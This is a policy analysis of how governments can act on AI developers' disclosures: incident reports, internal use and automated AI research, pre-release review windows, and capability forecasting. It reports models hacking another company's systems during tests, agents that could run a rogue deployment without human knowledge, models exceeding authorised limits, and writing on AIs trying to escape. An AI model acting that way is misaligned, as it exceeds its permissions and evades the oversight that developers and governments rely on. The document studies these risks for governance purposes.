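| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could find that a company met its standard even if that standard was weak.

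### Which responses the incidents caused

Some of these measures would probably have happened anyway. In June, Trump ordered work on a White House scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. The scheme was already finished, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), when the White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it. The meeting came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the timing alone could make the scheme look like a response to the attack.

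| Response | Under way before the July disclosure? | Sign of a link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing scheme | Yes | None known |
| House bill on incident reporting | Yes, introduced in June | Two Democrats joined in August |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft | Unclear | Weak: Cruz described its subject as biological and nuclear threats |
| White House accord | Apparently not | Its passage on unintended hacking |
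| December deadlines | No | They put the accord into practice |
| California's order on loss-of-control reporting and its lawsuit against OpenAI | No | Strong: the lawsuit is about the hack itself |

The accord is the clearest federal case. Its wording closely matches the companies' earlier disclosures, and it mentions models that hack by accident, which a plan about only weapons or foreign access would have had little reason to include. But political pressure may have mattered as much as the technical findings, and the two are hard to separate because both came from the same news stories.

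### Do warnings change policy?

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, questioned the widespread expectation that a clear warning would persuade companies and governments to slow down. He imagined a company that catches one of its models apparently trying to escape. Some employees would call it a one-off or say that the model was playing a role, and the company would be reluctant to give up a very valuable system while its rivals carried on.

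In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that warning shots would lead governments to restrict AI. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, and he expected AI to be harder to restrict because it has much more money behind it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic, whereas OpenAI admitted within days that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

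Innocent explanations appeared quickly in 2026, much as Shlegeris had predicted. The Claims Journal headline *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) presented the attack as an accident, and Anthropic at first blamed operations. But Anthropic withdrew its explanation after testing it, and both companies made sacrifices by pausing work. OpenAI's sacrifice was smaller than the one in Shlegeris's example, because the model it shut down was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, stayed in use.

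Soares's prediction fits federal law so far. Nearly five months after the attack, Congress had passed nothing in response. No federal agency is publicly known to have restricted a model because of the break-ins, although in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls over a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may have found it easier to act on foreign access, which they had legal power to restrict, than on a developer's internal tests. Still, the accord and California's actions are some response, and five months is a short time for Congress.

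In 2026, strong evidence prompted developers to act within weeks and led to voluntary promises and state action within months, but not to binding federal rules.

The remedy a government considers also depends on which explanation it accepts. If the cause was a faulty set-up, officials can require better isolation and monitoring of tests, which is fairly cheap. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. If the cause was a tendency in the models, better isolation would still help, but officials would also have reason to ask whether the developer should train a more capable model yet. The accord's auditors will check whether controls work, which mostly addresses faulty set-ups.

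### What would make a report harder to dismiss

A report should change an official's mind only as far as it is more likely under one explanation than another. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(report | misaligned) / P(report | innocent fault)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer's models have a serious tendency to attack outsiders, and would demand a delay at 20%. A report that is three times as likely if the models have this tendency than if they don't raises the probability to 14%, which is too low for the official to demand a delay. If the report is 20 times as likely, the probability rises to 51%, which is high enough. Details that rule out innocent explanations increase this ratio, but a more dramatic incident does not necessarily have a higher one.

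| Innocent explanation | Detail that would test it | What was available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the set-up | Reruns with the fault removed or the situation made clearer | Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 |
| It happens only in tests | Rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, including inside the company | Very little |
| One company's failing | The same test on several companies' models | Disclosures from three companies, but no common test by an outside body |
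| The developer has fixed it | Results for newer models | Anthropic's 30% rate for two newer models |

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a test when the company added the instructions and software that surround its public product. That is reassuring about customers' use, but staff may use models with fewer protections. Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits. In a letter of 2 September, his office complained that Anthropic had neither answered this question nor released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

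Even a true answer, like a count of incident reports, would need context, such as how many transcripts the company searched and how often its search method misses known cases. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.

Outside investigators can make a report more credible if the developer does not choose all their questions. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' full reasoning. But their agreement with OpenAI was limited almost entirely to the week from 7 to 13 July and excluded the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's plans to prevent another. The investigators could not say why nobody had acted on the signs in May. METR had earlier urged independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder. METR's agreement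 with Anthropic is broader because it includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

A government that wanted usable evidence could ask for the same access for its own investigators, the date on which staff first noticed a problem, and the names of the managers they told. A company could easily report the date and names, and would find it hard to dismiss them as a quirk of the test. They would also help officials see whether the company can recognise a warning before someone outside it is harmed.

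## Internal use of models and automated AI research

Most disclosure rules apply when a developer releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. In March 2026, before announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with the model compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

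Inside a company, a model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor, sometimes with access to systems that no customer can reach. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A transparency report published at release would come too late to warn officials of this risk.

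### Could AI speed up AI research?

If AI systems can improve AI, the improved systems can do still more of the research. In the full version of this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company could run many automated researchers in parallel, day and night, as long as it had the chips. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive sooner and leave governments less time to prepare. Defensive tools could arrive sooner too, but safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure.

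Anthropic has some evidence of fast progress on well-defined research tasks. It regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says its models are still much worse than people at choosing goals.

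A shortage of computing power could also limit the effect, because faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is research work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If both quadruple, progress is four times as fast.

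According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic had good reason to add research compute as its researchers became faster. AI might still have contributed indirectly if Anthropic added the compute because AI was useful. But if the added compute accounts for much of the acceleration, a limit on research compute could slow it.

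Estimates differ even more on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed, or about a 40-fold speedup. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a real fourfold speedup would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's estimate and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's.

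### Why the share of AI-written code says little

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google says AI generates 50% of its new code, according to Chan and colleagues. But Anthropic gave a much lower figure for its AI research and development as a whole in September, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026).

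Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it takes half of the working week and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

If coding takes half the time a job requires, reducing coding time to zero would make the job only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, even the amount of code produced can rise only to a limit, however fast coding becomes. Others at METR dispute his assumptions.

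Yet the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that code probably wouldn't have seemed worth writing before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A 2025 post from Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

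The share of code written by AI is also already about 80%, so it can rise by only about 20 percentage points, however much more of the research AI takes over.

### Better measures and their weaknesses

| Variable | How to measure it | How officials could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Record whether a person or a model wrote each accepted change | More code may not mean faster research |
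| Share of research compute directed by AI | Log each computing job and whether a person or an agent chose it | Wasteful agents raise the share, while an important decision may use almost no compute |
| Researchers' speed-up | Give similar tasks to people with and without AI, or survey staff | Staff may misjudge their own speed, and test tasks may be tidier than real research |
| Gap between internal and public models | Run the same tests on both on the same date | The gap shrinks at each release, even if research is speeding up |
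| Permissions given to internal agents | List the actions that agents may take without human approval | The list shows what agents may do, but they may do less or break the rules |

Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, cited in the company's February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Its earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Controlled comparisons are more reliable, but they need skilled volunteers and take longer.

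Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend using several together. They suggest that governments consider confidential reporting for four of them: AI's role in high-stakes research decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending. A rising compute share could mean chips are replacing researchers, but could also mean chips have become more expensive.

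There is no agreed danger level for any of these measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem and adds that Anthropic's published measures do not show whether staff understand the work that AI does for them. A company could review every AI-written change and still miss a serious fault if its reviewers no longer understood the system.

Confidentiality makes outside checks harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic's concern is a good reason for companies to send details to a government in confidence, because publishing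 them could speed up the research that worries officials. Officials who received the details would still face some of METR's difficulties, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### California's confidential summaries

California already has a confidential channel for information about internal use. Section 22757.12(d) of its Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for the Office of Emergency Services. A summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets a different reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office accepts the summaries through the same portal as incident reports.

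This wording leaves several gaps. The section requires a summary of assessments but does not require the developer to carry out any, though the developer's own safety framework may. The summary need not cover how much research AI does or how fast it is progressing. The duty also applies only to models above the law's compute threshold, so a model trained with less compute could do much of a company's research without appearing in a summary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly observes that early transparency laws do not focus on signs of automated AI research.

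After reading an alarming summary, the office can ask the developer questions, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment, test the model or stop the developer's staff from using it. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not provide for forwarding these summaries to other agencies. As with other disclosures, the Attorney General could sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but not over the danger the summary describes.

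Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to address.

OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that a model must now pass an internal review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A government could ask for the result of the first review, which would arrive earlier than any notice of release. But OpenAI conducts the review itself, and researchers can work with a model before the review takes place. The model that gained internet access in September was still a research model.

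### The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants federal officials to receive regular figures on automated research. It set out a detailed design in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the group's framework would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

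The August plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file quarterly reports, as American public companies do. They would also have four business days to report a material change in how far AI had automated their research.

The main figure would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check, so companies' own estimates, such as the number of human research hours that AI replaces, would only supplement them. Companies would also report what share of AI's autonomous output people examine, and whether human oversight meets conditions including these:

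- People can and do intervene before AI's output enters other research.
- The output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly.
- The supervisor has the information and resources to check that the system is safe.
- The review process keeps people in control of decisions that AI makes autonomously.

The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could respond to a worrying filing by examining the developer, requiring more reports or raising the next set of safety standards. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful report alone.

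Each developer's safety framework would also have to set thresholds for automated research and conditions for stopping development or deployment, including internal use. In an emergency, senior officials could order a temporary halt themselves, but a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. A rise in the share of research done autonomously would rarely be enough evidence on its own. The filings are therefore more likely to lead to an examination or a stricter standard than to a shutdown.

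The plan's biggest gap is that it does not say what counts as a "material" change. ARI leaves measurement rules to the regulator, which makes them easier to update, but a developer could delay reporting until the regulator sets a threshold. For example, a rule could require a filing whenever the autonomous share of compute rises by ten percentage points or agents are allowed to start large training runs without approval.

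### Proposals to track compute

Other proposals would make compute the main figure that companies disclose. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers. Auditors would check the reported split and look for hidden compute. Lifland mainly aims to let companies prove that they are keeping to a limit on research, such as 10% of their compute. He argues that delaying only large training runs would let better methods pile up unused, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

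*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could log the chips, user and type of work for each computing job. In its example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20% when a company slows down. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version of their method would be too easy to cheat, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead auditors. Officials could then trust a reported fall from 66% to 20%, but perhaps not one from 66% to 63%.

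The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 measures, including a transparency law. It favours policies that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be unlikely or harmless, which is a sensible test when experts disagree widely about how much automation would speed up AI research.

### Which decisions an early reading could change

An early reading would be most useful for decisions that officials can make before a developer releases a model. No government has agreed on thresholds for these decisions, so the readings below are suggestions.

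| Decision | Reading that would justify it | Existing power |
|---|---|---|
| Test an internal model | It performs much better than public models at a dangerous task, or its agents gain broad permissions | By agreement in the US and UK |
| Offer help with security | The internal model is far ahead of public ones and the company's defences are weak | US agencies can offer help |
| Inspect human oversight | AI output grows while people examine a falling share of it, or more faults get through | Mostly by agreement |
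| Update safety standards more often | Several audited measures show faster progress for two or more quarters | Depends on the law |
| Limit research compute or suspend internal use | Agents evade controls, or the company passes its own danger threshold without the promised safeguards | No express power in US federal law or the three state acts |

The case for inspecting oversight does not depend on knowing how much AI speeds up research. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code each day and staff examine 200 of them. If the agents start making 8,000 changes a day and staff still examine 200, the share examined falls from 20% to 2.5%. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault and staff catch every fault in the changes they examine, the number of faults missed rises from 8 a day to 78. An automated reviewer that caught a third of those 78 would leave 52.

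A regulator would need stronger evidence than better models to justify updating its standards more often, because models can improve for many reasons. But if research became twice as fast, a regulator that updated its standards once a year would see as much progress between updates as it used to see in two years. It would have to update them every six months to keep up as well as before.

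## Deployment plans and the time they give a government to act

A developer's plan for deploying a model outside the company covers the release date, who gets access first, whether the company will publish the weights, which safeguards apply and whether it can withdraw access later. The plan can change a government's decision because officials can use it to judge how long they can wait for better evidence and what they would risk by waiting, even though it adds little evidence about how dangerous the model is.

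### What each part of the plan changes

The release date matters because a review that finishes before launch does not delay sales. If officials need 35 days and learn of the model 30 days before launch, the developer loses five days of sales, rather than the 35 it would lose if they learned of the model on launch day.

Limiting early access to a small group reduces the possible harm while testing continues. Twenty vetted companies are less likely than the general public to include an attacker, and the developer can monitor them more closely. Officials would need the companies' names, because the dispute over Mythos Preview in the spring was partly about one partner.

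Officials can use the planned safeguards to decide which version of a model to test. A developer may block hacking requests from the public but allow them from vetted defenders, in which case testing the public version would reveal little about what the defenders could do. If the developer changes its filters after the test, officials may need to repeat it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. De Mooy points out a drawback, which is that customers learned without warning that the government could cut off an important supplier. But nobody can recall weights once they are published, because anyone may have copied them. Users can also remove the safeguards.

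In the earlier example, with a loss of 100 and a delay that cost 4, the decision threshold was 4%, or 20% if a delay averted only a fifth of the loss. The 4% threshold applies to published weights, because only a delay can avert the loss. The 20% threshold applies to a hosted model if the developer could withdraw it in time to avert the other four fifths. A 14% chance that a model is dangerous, as with the flagged models in that example, would justify delaying the publication of its weights but not its release on the developer's own servers.

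The 80% figure is optimistic if the harm is fast or hard to notice. Officials can still correct some mistakes about a hosted model after its release. If a developer plans to publish the weights, however, they have to finish everything beforehand, including any warning to hospitals and banks that need time to patch their systems. Governments therefore need the earliest notice when weights will be published.

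### Notice windows compared

The draft order that President Trump declined to sign in May 2026 would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the tech industry in an order that had otherwise barely changed.

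The last column of the table shows how long a 35-day review would hold up a release if it had to finish first.

| Rule | Notice | Measured from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry request, May 2026 | 14 days | Release | 21 days |
| Signed US order | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners | At least 5 days |
| Draft US order | Up to 90 days | Wider release | None, if the developer gives at least 35 days |
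| EU AI Act | Within two weeks | The model's meeting the compute threshold, or the provider's learning that it will | Depends on the training schedule |
| California, New York and Illinois | None in advance | – | 35 days, though these states cannot require a review |

The 30 days in the US order are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only three would still comply. But the period ends when trusted partners get the model. If a developer gives the full 30 days and then spends a month on a limited preview, officials have about 60 days before the public launch.

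The EU's notice period starts during training, so the notice can arrive much earlier. In the earlier example, a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations over about 13 weeks passes the EU's threshold in the second week. The notice is due in the fourth week, about nine weeks before the main training run ends. But the notice concerns compute and need not include a release date or a plan for the weights, so the AI Office would have to ask for them.

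Under the three state laws, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. A state might learn of an unreleased model sooner from the confidential summaries of internal use, but these do not have to include a launch date. New York and Illinois require a developer to provide a current statement of its identity and ownership before it deploys a model, but officials cannot learn from that statement that a particular model is coming.

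Notice of a plan and access to the model could have separate deadlines. A developer can easily give a likely launch date 90 days ahead, but testers given access that early would often get an unfinished version, and later training could make their results out of date. Officials could use the extra two months to reserve testers and settle confidentiality terms. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to prepare too, by arranging staff with security clearances and allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

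### A 30-day review

This invented calendar assumes that the developer gives the full 30 days and that nothing goes badly wrong.

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The developer provides access, and officials set up secure computers and confirm the model version |
| 4–13 | Testers run the first tests, with safeguards on and off |
| 14–18 | They repeat tests that failed for technical reasons or gave unclear results |
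| 19–21 | They write up the results, and other agencies read them |
| 22–23 | Officials decide |
| 24–26 | The developer replies |
| 27–30 | The developer fixes any problems, and testers check the fixes |

Officials have two days to decide. If access takes three days longer than planned, either officials have to delay the decision or the testers have to skip part of their work. A 14-day window would end on the first day of repeat tests.

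Recent cases suggest that parts of this calendar are optimistic. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the British cyber test, took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take three weeks if done one after another, so testers need enough computers to do them at the same time. The British institute published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, although a private briefing could be much quicker than a public report. Fixes can also take longer than four days. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while Anthropic trained a new filter and American officials tested it. A fix that took 18 days here would delay the release by two weeks.

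### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best documented case of officials changing a deployment plan before launch. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, including at White House meetings that chief executive Sam Altman attended in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials its release plans and the capabilities of its three models, of which Sol was the strongest. OpenAI rated all three "High" for cyber risk and for biological and chemical risk, as Quartz (2026) reported, but none "Critical" for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. On one hacking benchmark, though, it was competitive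 with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

The comparison to Mythos may have mattered most. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The request to stagger the release came out of OpenAI's talks with the National Cyber Director's staff and the White House science office. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

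Altman told his staff on Wednesday 24 June and spoke that day to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo on Thursday, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The preview opened on Friday to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

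CAISI, the federal testing body, continued testing the models during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about six weeks after officials first saw them.

It is hard to identify a law that lets the government require approval before a model is released. A White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required approval without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

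But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that action an implicit threat to every later model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also considers the voluntary programme involuntary in practice. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company said it agreed because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. A company in its position would probably have given the same reason whether or not it felt threatened.

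The case shows that a voluntary disclosure can trigger a government decision, but what the 13 days achieved is less clear. According to De Mooy, the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra tests found anything. Officials already had about a month, as long as the whole calendar above, and still wanted more testing at launch. They may have seen demonstrations during that month without being able to run their own tests. Lutnick's question to Altman also suggests that nobody was clearly in charge of deciding when the review was complete.

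OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. One 13-day delay is unlikely to have either effect, but an unpredictable delay at every launch might.

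### What the August framework leaves unknown

The framework that the June order called for was supposed to make this process repeatable. The administration finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The cyber threshold is classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. Still, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

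Some of the framework's contents leaked after a meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is closed (its weights are not public), has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

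Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results but leaves less time to fix problems. The limit on employees' access could reduce the risks of internal use, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, calls a blind spot in many earlier proposals. The limit also gives developers a reason to offer a short review period, because their researchers would lose some use of their best model until the review ends.

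De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left three basic questions about timing open, and nothing public has answered them since.

First, the clock could start when the developer asks whether its model is covered, when the National Security Agency decides that it is, or when testers can use it. If it starts with the developer's question and the agency takes ten days to answer, a third of the window will have passed before testing begins.

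Nobody outside the process knows what justifies an extension. A failed test or missing documents would be reasonable grounds. A new version of the model is a harder case. If every change restarted the review, developers would avoid making late safety fixes, but if no change did, a company might release a different model from the one officials approved.

It is unclear what happens if the 30 days end without a decision. The order's ban on mandatory preclearance implies the developer can go ahead, but after the events of June, few companies would be confident of that.

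Outsiders also do not know which trusted partners get early access or whether they can include foreign governments (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In late August, the National Security Agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

The biggest known gap is that the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. The government therefore has no notice window for the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Nolan adds that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies probably would not have given early notice under a voluntary American scheme anyway. For their models, the best warning may be a closed model's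 test results, since Britain's testers estimate that open models trail closed ones by only four to six months.

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was an early chance to see the framework at work. OpenAI announced that week that only selected testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The model went to a limited group of organisations before paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) describes the safeguards in detail but does not mention a government review, so it does not help answer the questions about timing.

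### Release or delay when time runs out

De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. Every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

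The main argument for release by default concerns officials' incentives. If a model stays off the market until officials act, they can block it by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor go ahead. A deadline also gives an agency a reason to start testing promptly.

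The advantage of delay by default is that a developer that wants to launch will answer questions quickly. Under release by default, it could gain by answering slowly until the time runs out. An understaffed agency would also miss more deadlines in a busy month, and dangerous models might then be released before testing is finished. Pausing the clock while the developer owes the agency information would remove the gain from answering slowly, but it would not help an understaffed agency meet its deadlines.

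When a review ends without a result, the better default depends on whether the release can be undone. Suppose officials still think there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. For a hosted model, the threshold is 20%, so releasing it clearly has the lower expected loss. For published weights, the threshold is 4% if the loss is still 100, which also favors release. But people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. If this triples the loss to 300, the threshold falls to about 1.3%, and a delay has the lower expected loss.

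Given these numbers, a developer should release a hosted model when time runs out, perhaps to a limited group first, but should wait for a short, fixed period before publishing weights. The wait makes sense only if officials can finish the test in that period, since an open-ended delay would eventually do more harm than it prevented.

In the United States, a binding delay of this kind would probably need a new law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, including open ones, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Developers might still challenge a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. Even if the law survived that challenge, it could not stop a company in China from publishing weights there.

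## Using developers' data to forecast capabilities

A review before release concerns one finished model, but governments also make decisions that depend on what models will be able to do a year or more later. A legislature sets a testing agency's budget before anyone has trained the models that the agency will test. Similarly, a power company that replaces old equipment this year is preparing for attacks it may face next year.

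A disclosure that could never stop a release may still change these decisions. Planned training runs, for example, are a good reason to hire testers even though they are a poor reason to block a particular model. The date a law takes effect also depends on a forecast. New York's governor first signed the state's act in December 2025, about a year before it comes into force, and the EU began enforcing its AI Act's rules on the most capable models about two years after adopting the act.

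### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
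2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had.
3. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of budget.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance is exactly one half when t = h.

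A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's success rate on an individual two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would take longer than someone who knows the project.

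*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The paper found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

### When could models do a month's work?

A person working full time takes about a month to finish a 160-hour task. If the horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches that length is

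months = doubling time × log2(160 / 27)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, here 2.57. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about nine months, until August 2027. However, METR's original data showed a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it takes 18 months, until May 2028.

The starting figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's older data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

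| True horizon in November 2026 | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |
| 27 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 14 months | 26 months |

An error in the starting figure shifts the forecast by the same number of months however far away the target is, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead officials look. The doubling time is therefore the more important figure for long-term decisions, such as a law or a building programme.

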